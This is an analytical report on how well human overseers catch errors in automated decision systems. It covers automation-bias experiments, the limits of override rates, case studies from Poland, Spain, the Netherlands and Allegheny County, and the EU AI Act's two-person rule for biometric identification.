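### What helps people catch errors

**Training** makes people check more, but it doesn't make them reliable. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but Bahner and colleagues thought this might not be enough to prevent over-reliance completely. In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of teaching did not stop physicians from following planted errors. Training may do more to help people use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*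 cites recent work suggesting stronger benefits when physicians have had AI training or work with the model more collaboratively.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

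**Explanations** have a poor record of helping people catch wrong output, although the AI Act expects overseers to be able to interpret what a system produces. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians cases of respiratory failure, some with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. It still cut accuracy by 9.1 points when it came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, even though these parts were often irrelevant. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of medical language models, also concludes that the visual explanations did not remove the harm. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

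This fits the student loan case, where an explanation of the score helps only an official who can also open the income record. In Kuhl and Bush's experiment, explanations even made participants overcorrect. When those who had received explanations later worked alone, they chose against the system's bias, replacing one unfair preference with another.

**Judging before seeing the output** reduces anchoring to some extent. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide first or wait for the advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. Participants disliked the most effective designs, so office staff are likely to look for ways round such a step.

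Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found a different drawback in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional view before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. CORA's users also answered first, but still gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system disagreed and was wrong. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, so the order may matter less than designers hope.

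**A warning about a particular case** looks more promising than a general warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

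The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because it shows people where to look. A benefits office could copy this by having independent software mark the most doubtful flags. But the physicians then depended on a second set of models, and an error that all the models share would get a green light, which would give an official even less reason to open the file.

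**Seeded test cases**, which Spain's AESIA and the EDPS both recommend in some form, address another problem, which is that people miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay accurate when targets became rare again. Airport scanners use a related method, inserting pictures of fake weapons into images of real luggage.

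Planted errors could do the same for officials who check a fraud score, but the evidence is indirect. Experiments on AI advice routinely plant errors to test people, but few seem to have tested whether doing so regularly over months keeps reviewers alert. Finding a knife in an image is also easier to score than spotting an unfair suspension. An office that plants only crude mistakes, such as a negative income, would train its staff to find that kind of mistake.

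### From the laboratory to the office

The size of these effects will not carry over to a benefits office. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the two trials with planted errors, as were nearly a third of the later ones in the mammography experiment and about 2% in the pathology trial. Physicians who see three errors in six cases may well become suspicious, whereas learned carelessness develops over a long run of correct output. However, the first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were all correct, which may have made them unusually trusting.

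Office conditions probably make oversight worse than it is in experiments. Participants in experiments know that researchers are studying them, work for an hour or two, and have no queue of cases or manager with a target to meet. An office that allows two minutes per file would not reproduce the conditions of the Pakistani trial, in which physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

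In other ways, officials are better placed than participants in experiments. A physician reading a written case can't examine the patient, but an official can phone the claimant or ask for a payslip. She may also know that seasonal workers in her town always look suspicious in March. If she has the time and authority to use such knowledge, she might catch errors that no laboratory participant could. The meta-analysis supports this, since combinations of people and AI did best where people were better at the task than the AI.

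Feedback also differs. An official who wrongly clears a fraudulent claim may hear about it from an auditor, but if she wrongly upholds a suspension, she learns of it only if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the result. She will therefore tend to learn only from the first kind of mistake. Feedback is worse in hiring, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, and people may not agree on which shortlist was fair, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out.

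The direction of the results carries over better. Physicians, radiologists and recruiters all moved towards wrong or biased output in experiments with different designs, and training and explanations rarely prevented this. The main exception is the experiment with Dutch civil servants, which compared an algorithm with a human adviser and took place in unusual circumstances. A regulator could therefore reasonably expect some of a system's errors to get past its overseers, and ask the office to show how many.

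### Why the override rate does not measure effectiveness

The figure an office is most likely to offer is its override rate, which is easy to calculate if the logs record what reviewers decided. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims as suspicious, and 400 of the claimants are innocent. Reviewers in one office, who have some skill, reject 25% of the wrong flags, which clears 100 innocent people, and 5% of the right ones, which lets 30 fraudulent claims through. They reject 130 of the 1,000 flags, an override rate of 13%.

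Reviewers in a second office don't read the files. They know that management would find an override rate of zero embarrassing, so they reject 130 flags at random, which again gives an override rate of 13%. Since 40% of all the flags are wrong, about 52 of the rejected flags will be wrong.

| | Skilled reviewers | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags rejected, out of 400 | 100 | 52 |
| Right flags rejected, out of 600 | 30 | 78 |
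| Override rate | 13% | 13% |
| Innocent people still under suspicion | 300 | 348 |
| Errors of both kinds after review | 330 | 426 |

Without review there would have been 400 errors, so the random reviewers made the decisions less accurate overall. The skilled reviewers made them more accurate but still missed three out of every four innocent people. The override rate does not measure whether reviewers improved accuracy or how many innocent people they missed.

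It can also hide unfairness by skilled reviewers. Suppose half of the 400 innocent claimants are migrants, and 80 of the 100 people the reviewers clear are non-migrants. The reviewers have then cleared 40% of the innocent non-migrants and 10% of the innocent migrants. The office's figures for overrides and errors caught would be the same if the reviewers had cleared both groups at the same rate.

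Measuring effectiveness requires two numbers, the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject and the share of correct flags that they reject. To calculate them, the office has to establish independently which flags were wrong, for example by having experienced investigators examine a random sample of closed cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision.

What an office can learn about its reviewers depends on which flags it samples. Among the flags that reviewers upheld, about 34% were wrong in the first office and 40% in the second, a gap that a sample of 100 cases could easily miss. Among the flags they rejected, 77% were wrong in the first office and 40% in the second, so a few dozen cases would probably show which office's reviewers were reading the files. But if the first office sampled only rejected flags, it would miss the 300 innocent people whom its skilled reviewers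 had left under suspicion.

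## Public decisions where officials were formally in charge

In four public systems, one each in Poland, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States, officials could reject the software's output. Polish counsellors and Spanish police officers rarely did. Dutch benefits staff investigated families without knowing why a model had selected them. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with the software's score about a third of the time, and researchers found evidence that they had good reasons. The override figures count different things in each country, so it is easier to compare what officials could see and what burdens they faced if they disagreed.

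### Poland: profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. The software scored the answers to 24 questions from 0 to 8 points each and used a formula to turn the points into a profile. Eight answers came from existing records, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of support. Those in the third were shut out of the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

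The counsellor had the final decision and, if she disagreed with the software, could choose another profile and type in her reasons. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that 49.3% of counsellors had done this at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, a later study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), puts the share below 4%. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, so at the lower rate a counsellor with an average caseload would have changed one or two profiles. About half of the counsellors had used the option, so ignorance of it can't be the main reason they changed so few.

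Changing a profile took time and attracted attention. The software displayed a warning that the system registers all changes, and the ministry could inspect the reasons. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at roughly seven minutes each, which filled the working day and left no time to write justifications.

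The ministry's handbook also steered counsellors towards one kind of override, telling them they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This made the override a way to catch cheating by the unemployed rather than mistakes by the software.

Even counsellors who criticised the tool were reluctant to overrule it openly. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, attribute this to policy and to how offices organised the work, and found that staff also worked around the tool without correcting it. The earlier interviews include examples of this. The software had no answer option for homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people were placed in the third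 profile whatever the scoring suggested. In the records, these cases would look like agreement with the software, so the 0.58% understates how much people influenced the results, though not all of that influence helped the unemployed.

Counsellors also had no good way to recognise a wrong profile. The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs, but internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur analysed show that the ministry adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. The shares that Niklas reports are far from both sets of targets. Nobody had analysed whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. Since the profiles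 weren't estimates of anything, a counsellor who thought one was unfair couldn't show that it was inaccurate.

The ministry kept the formula secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, sued, and in 2016 an administrative court ruled that the formula was public information. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government's own evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system.

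Poland's ombudsman took the profiling rules to the Constitutional Tribunal, partly because people had no separate way to challenge their profile. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal (2018) decided the case on 6 June without a public hearing. According to its later summary, the lack of a separate remedy was compatible with the constitution. The Tribunal struck down the provision that left the method of profiling, including the personal data involved, to a minister's regulation, because it belonged in an act of parliament. The judgment therefore rested on who may make the rules, not on whether counsellors had any real control. The government withdrew profiling in 2019.

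### Spain: the VioGén risk score

Spain's interior ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007 to monitor violence against women by partners and former partners. When a woman reports a man, an officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. The software then rates the risk that he will attack her again, and the rating guides how much protection the police give her.

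Spanish police train officers to overrule VioGén's risk rating if the evidence warrants it, although the protocol appears to have let them raise a rating but not lower it. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), an article from the New York Times, reports that officers accepted about 95% of the ratings. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same figure. Both may well use the same official data, so the two sources may not be independent.

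The officer has more information than the Polish counsellor. She can talk to the woman, and other officers have usually begun to investigate. But she may not know how to interpret what she hears. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, few officers have training in gender-based violence, and some of those without it rely blindly on the result. There seems to be no reliable figure for how long an assessment takes.

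The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), also from the New York Times, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to the police in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and went free the next day. Seven weeks later he fatally stabbed Hemid, who was 32, and then killed himself.

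The New York Times counted 247 women killed by current or former partners since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In 55 of 98 such killings that judges had reviewed, the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low.

That alarming figure is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because most cases receive a low rating. Suppose 90,000 women have a low rating and one in 10,000 of them is killed, while 10,000 have a high rating and one in 1,250 is killed. Nine women die in the first group and eight in the second. More than half of the victims had a low rating, even though the system correctly identified a group at eight times the risk. An officer looking at one low rating would also have little chance of knowing that the woman would be killed. By January 2020, 600,000 cases had gone through VioGén, so well under one in 2,000 cases ended in a killing.

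Like an override rate, the 95% figure doesn't show whether officers caught mistakes. That would require comparing what happened to the women whose ratings officers changed with what happened to those whose ratings they kept. AlgorithmWatch, which is critical of the system, says that it performs reasonably well and that hardly anyone believes things would be better without it. But critics think it may have systematically underestimated risk, in which case officers who accept nearly every rating pass the underestimates on. Some victims' organisations say that no woman who has reported a man to the police should be rated low risk, because the abuser may treat the report as a challenge.

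Outside scrutiny came late. Eticas (2024) had offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit. Officials welcomed the offer but did not act on it, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, by reverse-engineering the system. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk rating. These women were not a random sample, because they came to the audit through a survivors' organisation, and the audit could reconstruct the system only in part. The 35% figure still matters, because a woman who doesn't know that her rating is low can't tell anyone that it is wrong.

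In January 2025 the interior ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest rating, no appreciable risk, so every reported case now starts at low risk or above. This change protects women whose officers would not have raised the rating themselves. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, told the New York Times that data from health and education services would make the system more accurate. There seems to be no public data on whether officers now depart from the rating more often.

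### The Netherlands: the childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out afterwards what they were entitled to. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" trained on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model using reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee.

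The model gave each application points on several dozen risk factors. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant for manual review. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government replied to Amnesty International that using citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since the model treated people differently depending on whether they had Dutch nationality.

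The civil servant was formally in charge and could clear the family or label it fraudulent. But she was not told why the score was high, so she was looking for a problem without knowing what kind, and any small defect she found would seem to confirm the model. She also came too late to prevent the first harm, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a gate for the accusation of fraud but not for the suspension of payments.

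No override rate for these reviewers appears to be public, so the closest available evidence is how the authorities handled the cases they pursued. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for them to reclaim all the benefits a family had received and stop future payments. The amounts easily reached tens of thousands of euros. If parents labelled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without any official judging the individual case, and denied them the right to repay in instalments.

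The tax authorities were also under pressure to find fraud, because they had to show that their detection methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves. A reviewer who cleared a family added nothing to the amount recovered.

Officials also showed prejudice. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authorities investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". This makes it doubtful that a better-informed reviewer would have corrected the model. If her screen had listed "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason for the score, she might have accepted it as a good reason.

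Much of the damage would also have occurred without the software. If a contract lacked a signature, the application was incomplete and a high score for inaccuracy was arguably correct. The family was ruined because a rule took away its whole benefit over a small defect. An official who agreed with every correct score would still have harmed many parents, and she had no obvious way to override the rule.

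Parents' appeals failed for two reasons. When parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the authorities refused to say, so parents didn't know what to prove. The courts, which were independent and had more legal authority than any caseworker, also accepted the strict reading of the law. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, had long held that the law required the authorities to reclaim the full amount and left no room to consider whether that was proportionate.

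People outside the process made the affair public. The National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in August 2017. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament kept pressing, the data protection authority reported on the use of nationality in July 2020, and in December that year the parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. The government resigned in January 2021. By the middle of that year, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received compensation of €30,000 or more. Families had lost homes and jobs, and some marriages had ended.

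In February 2024 a further official inquiry concluded that the childcare benefit failings could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they regard people's constitutional rights (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission was urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

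### Allegheny County: screeners who departed from the score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone line for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the tool plays no part in that decision. The tool uses county records, such as earlier welfare cases, time in jail and use of public health services, to produce a score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years.

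A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, sees the score and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate unless a supervisor approves an exception. The county has always described the tool as advisory.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied decisions made while a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of its inputs, so that screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared both versions with the staff's decisions. Decisions had moved towards the score after the tool was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is rare evidence from real cases that people can tell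 good output from bad without knowing there is a fault.

Having other sources probably helped the screeners. They had heard the caller's account and could open many of the records the software used. If a faulty input inflated a score, the family's file wouldn't support it.

Staff still followed some wrong scores, though, and the study measured their decisions, not what happened to the children. The fault also affected inputs, which screeners could look up, whereas some errors come from what the model learned. The county holds more records on families who depend on public services than on those who pay for private care, so the model can treat poverty as a sign of risk. A screener who checks such a family's records will find that they are accurate, and she will have no way to see that the tool gives them too much weight.

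A second study suggests that staff compensated for some of this. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the staff who made them. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reported Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of reported white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly.

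The Associated Press reported on this research in April 2022 and added that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. County officials replied that staff could always override the tool and called the research hypothetical. They were right that it was hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The 20-point gap comes from a policy the researchers constructed, under which the county would investigate the highest-scoring cases until it reached a comparable number. The study shows that staff were fairer than that policy by one measure, but not that staff are fairer with the tool than without it.

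Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) come closer to that question. In an evaluation that the county commissioned, they compared its screening before and after it adopted the tool. They found a modest gain in accuracy among the children whom the county investigated and a smaller racial gap in the cases it then opened. They found no evidence that individual screeners had become more consistent.

Nobody knows how many of the reported children in each group were in danger, so a smaller gap may not be a more accurate one. If staff narrowed the gap by dismissing reports about Black children who needed help, that would be a failure. If the remaining 9 points reflect prejudice among callers, the gap is still too wide. Cheng and colleagues found that human decisions had a more complicated effect on accuracy than on disparity, and that the effect on accuracy depended on how they measured it. Their measure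 is also flawed because it relies on removal from home, which is a decision by the same agency and not a direct measure of harm to a child.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed child welfare staff. How far staff relied on the tool's score depended on what they knew about the family beyond the data, what they believed the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation about using it. Many saw a mismatch between the tool's aim of predicting removal over two years and their own aim of judging whether a child was safe now. Staff may therefore have sometimes disagreed with the score because they were answering a different question, not because the software was wrong.

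Outsiders could study all this because the county had published documentation and shared its data with them, which few public bodies do. Criticism continued despite this openness. Oregon announced in 2022 that it would drop a tool inspired by Allegheny's. In early 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the county's tool discriminated against families with disabilities, but the county kept using it.

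### Authority, time, information and incentives

| | Poland | Spain | Netherlands | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could change any profile, with written reasons | Could change the rating, apparently only upwards | Could clear a family, but not soften the penalty | Could depart from the score; a supervisor had to approve this for the highest scores |
| Departures from the output | 0.58%, later below 4% | About 5% | No known figure | About a third |
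| Time | 5.2 minutes per interview on average | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but a supervisor also considered each case |
| Information | Answers from a short interview; not the formula or the quotas | The woman's account and the investigation, often without specialist training | The application, but no reasons for the score | The caller's account, county records and the score |
| Incentives | Against changing a profile | Unclear; accepting the rating was easier | Towards finding fraud | Mixed, with some pressure to follow the tool |

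Officials in all four places had formal authority, so it explains little about their differences. Allegheny stands out because screeners had a second source of information about each family, and because a recommendation against the score led to a conversation with a supervisor. A Polish counsellor who disagreed with the output had to justify her disagreement in writing to a ministry that might check it. Both offices made it harder to depart from the output, but only Allegheny's staff did so regularly.

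These four cases differ in too many ways to prove which condition mattered most. They are also not typical. The Dutch affair is well known because it was a catastrophe, and researchers could study Allegheny because it let them in. An office that misused a poor score without causing a scandal or admitting researchers would not appear among such cases. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish tool, supports the idea that circumstances matter. It argues that research has concentrated on the mental limits of people who oversee software and neglected the setting in which they work, and identifies four types of contextual factors, including policy.

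The AI Act might not have applied to all of these systems. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe the Polish tool as a simple rule-based system and say an earlier article mistook it for AI. If they are right, the Act's oversight duties would not cover it, although it determined what help millions of people could get. The Act lists police assessments of the risk that someone will become a victim of crime as a high-risk use, which covers VioGén's purpose, but it is less certain that a questionnaire with statistical weights is an AI system. The Dutch model learned from past cases and affected access to benefits, so it should qualify as high-risk AI. Allegheny is outside the EU, and even within the EU, no entry in Annex III clearly covers a decision to investigate parents for neglect.

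If the Act had applied to every system from the start, it would have helped reviewers most by giving them information. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, which a Dutch reviewer who got a high score without reasons could not do. The Act's requirement that providers examine their data for bias might have done more, because it applies before any family has lost its payments and does not depend on a reviewer's good will. In Poland, the ministry would have had to explain the tool's purpose and limitations in its instructions, and would have struggled to describe profiles as a measure of need while setting quotas for them.

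The Act would have done little to give Polish counsellors more time. It does not limit caseloads, and the ministry that wanted the interviews would also have written the instructions on how long they should take.

The Act would have changed officials' authority least. A reviewer in the Netherlands could already reject the model's flag, and the Act's power to override covers the system's output, not the law that turned a missing signature into a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The Act also would not have given Polish job seekers the separate appeal that the Constitutional Tribunal found unnecessary.

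Incentives are the largest gap. The Polish warning that the system records every change would probably be lawful under the AI Act, which requires logs. The Act does not forbid a benefits authority from financing its fraud detection with the money it recovers. A fundamental rights impact assessment would not have to mention the recovery target that gave reviewers a reason to keep a family under suspicion. Levitina (2024) argues more generally in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

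In Spain, the AI Act's training requirement would have addressed a known weakness, since few officers had studied gender-based violence. It is less clear that trained officers would have saved Lobna Hemid. They might have recognised signs that 35 yes-or-no answers could not capture, or they might have found nothing to contradict her low rating. VioGén 2 removed the lowest rating. This does not depend on the officer, but it would not have changed Hemid's rating, which was one step higher.

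## Biometric identification and the two-person rule

A Spanish police officer could accept a VioGén rating on her own. For systems that identify people at a distance, usually by their faces, Article 14(5) of the AI Act instead forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the Act's most specific rule on human oversight. But the law can exempt the police, border authorities and asylum offices, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

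### What remote biometric identification is

The AI Act's definition of remote biometric identification, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes, covers AI that identifies people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This data includes measurements of a face or a gait. To identify a face, software turns it into a set of numbers, compares them with those for each face in the database, and reports the faces whose similarity passes a threshold. It can do this live, with a street camera, or afterwards, with a still from last month's CCTV, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. Recital 17, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a passport gate falls outside the definition.

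False matches are hard to spot because the software selects people who resemble the suspect, and larger databases contain more such people. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes FACESNXT, a Florida sheriff's office system that holds about 15 million police photos and 25 million driving licence photos. If one photo in a million passed the match threshold by chance, a search would return about 40 strangers who resembled the person in the CCTV footage.

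### Who the two people can be

Article 14(5) of the AI Act formally addresses the provider, whose oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action or decision on an unconfirmed match. Most of Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do things, so the stronger wording here makes it harder for the provider of a face-search tool to argue that supplying the right controls is enough. The provider could comply by locking each match until two people have entered a verdict from separate accounts. The word "action" should also cover an officer who stops someone in the street without making a formal decision.

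The Act has this rule because an incorrect match can do harm, according to recital 73 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The recital also allows the two people to work for the same organisation, and one of them to be the person operating the system. The checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record them. Article 12 of the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each result.

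On this reading, a second operator could confirm an alert two seconds after the first accepted it. But the binding text requires the identification to be "separately verified and confirmed", and someone who sees the first operator's confirmation before looking at the face is hardly verifying it separately. A log of only names and times would not show whether the second check was separate.

### The exception for police, borders and asylum

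The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Without such a law, the rule still applies, and a police chief who is short of staff cannot waive it herself. The European Commission's summary of the article mentions an exception for "specific law enforcement or border control scenarios", which wrongly makes it sound automatic.

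The case for the exception is strongest in live scanning, where a suspect may disappear into a crowd within seconds, or at a small border post with one officer on duty at night. It is much weaker for a search using a month-old CCTV still, when officers can usually wait ten minutes for a colleague to check the match. Since the operator can be one of the two people, even a team scanning live from a van would often have enough staff. A law that exempted all police use because live scanning is urgent would be hard to defend as proportionate.

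No member state seems to have used the exception to the two-person rule so far. In November 2025, the Swedish government sent a draft law on live facial recognition to the council that reviews bills. Under the draft, *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), a prosecutor or court would authorise each use for a particular person, in a set area and for at most a month. None of its 18 sections mentions the two-person rule or sets it aside, so the rule would apply. However, the government wanted the law to start on 1 May 2026, and Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to such systems until December 2027. The police could have scanned crowds for 19 months before the Act required a second person.

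Ireland shows another way around the rule. The Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* lets the Irish police carry out "biometric analysis". According to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, the justice minister distinguished this from identification because it only filters or sorts material and does not compare it with a database. Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, called the term a way to "sidestep" European law. If the minister is right, Article 14(5) does not cover software that follows an unknown man through hours of CCTV, so the software needs no exemption. Police would still come to the man's door if an officer recognised him, rightly or wrongly.

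The minister also argued that the AI Act applies directly whatever the Irish parliament does. But Biometric Update's *Ireland body camera bill prompts debate over use of recorded footage* notes that Ireland is not automatically bound by all of the Act's policing rules. The Act's recitals list the limits on live use and Article 26(10) among the rules that don't bind Ireland. The government has planned separate legislation on identification and promises that live use will comply with Article 5 of the Act (the Irish Government's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation*).

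*Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte*, published by Humanistische Union, reports that critics of German draft laws that would let the police search for faces online object that the drafts do not provide for human review of automated analyses. This omission is a weakness, but it would not create an exemption from Article 14(5).

If a state exempted its police from the two-person rule, they would keep their other oversight duties. The rule would then protect people mainly against private companies and public bodies outside the exempted fields. These uses are few, since data protection law already forbids most private facial recognition in public places, but a bank's search for a fraudster may be an important one. The Act defines law enforcement as work by the authorities "or on their behalf", so a bank that searched on its own initiative would probably remain bound by the rule and need two people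 to confirm the match before it passed a name to the police.

### Searches of recorded images and live use

Under Article 26(10) of the AI Act, when the police search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person, a court or an administrative authority must authorise the search in advance or within 48 hours. The Swedish Government's *Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2025) proposes a procedure for this. Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and requires the police to document each use in the case file.

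No authorisation is needed for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Typically, the police have a picture of a thief and want a name. This kind of search is also the most likely to identify the wrong person, because only the face connects the person it finds with the crime.

Under the third subparagraph of Article 26(10), the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on anyone "based solely on the output" of such a system. An arrest surely has such an effect, though it is less clear that a brief identity check does. The exception in Article 14(5) does not affect this ban, so an exempted force would still need something besides the match before arresting anyone.

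It is uncertain how much more than the software's output an arrest needs. If an officer compares the two photos and agrees with the software, the arrest no longer rests literally on the output alone, but the officer has only rechecked the resemblance that made the software choose this person. The better reading would require evidence from another source, such as a phone record that puts the suspect near the shop. The data protection authorities' view that token human involvement does not count supports this reading, although they were interpreting the GDPR.

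Live use has been subject to stricter limits since February 2025. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live identification in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In urgent cases, the police may start before approval if they request it within 24 hours. Here too, the police may not take an adverse decision based on the output alone.

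### How well people compare faces

Two checkers help only if they can tell similar strangers apart, and people are bad at this. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photos on ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. On further tests they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job.

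White and three co-authors then tested people on the task that facial recognition creates for its users. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), participants looked for a person in lists of similar faces that software had picked from a large passport database. They made errors in more than half of the decisions on adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did about as well as students, while specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Long, specialised training or careful selection therefore seems to improve accuracy, while routine practice doesn't.

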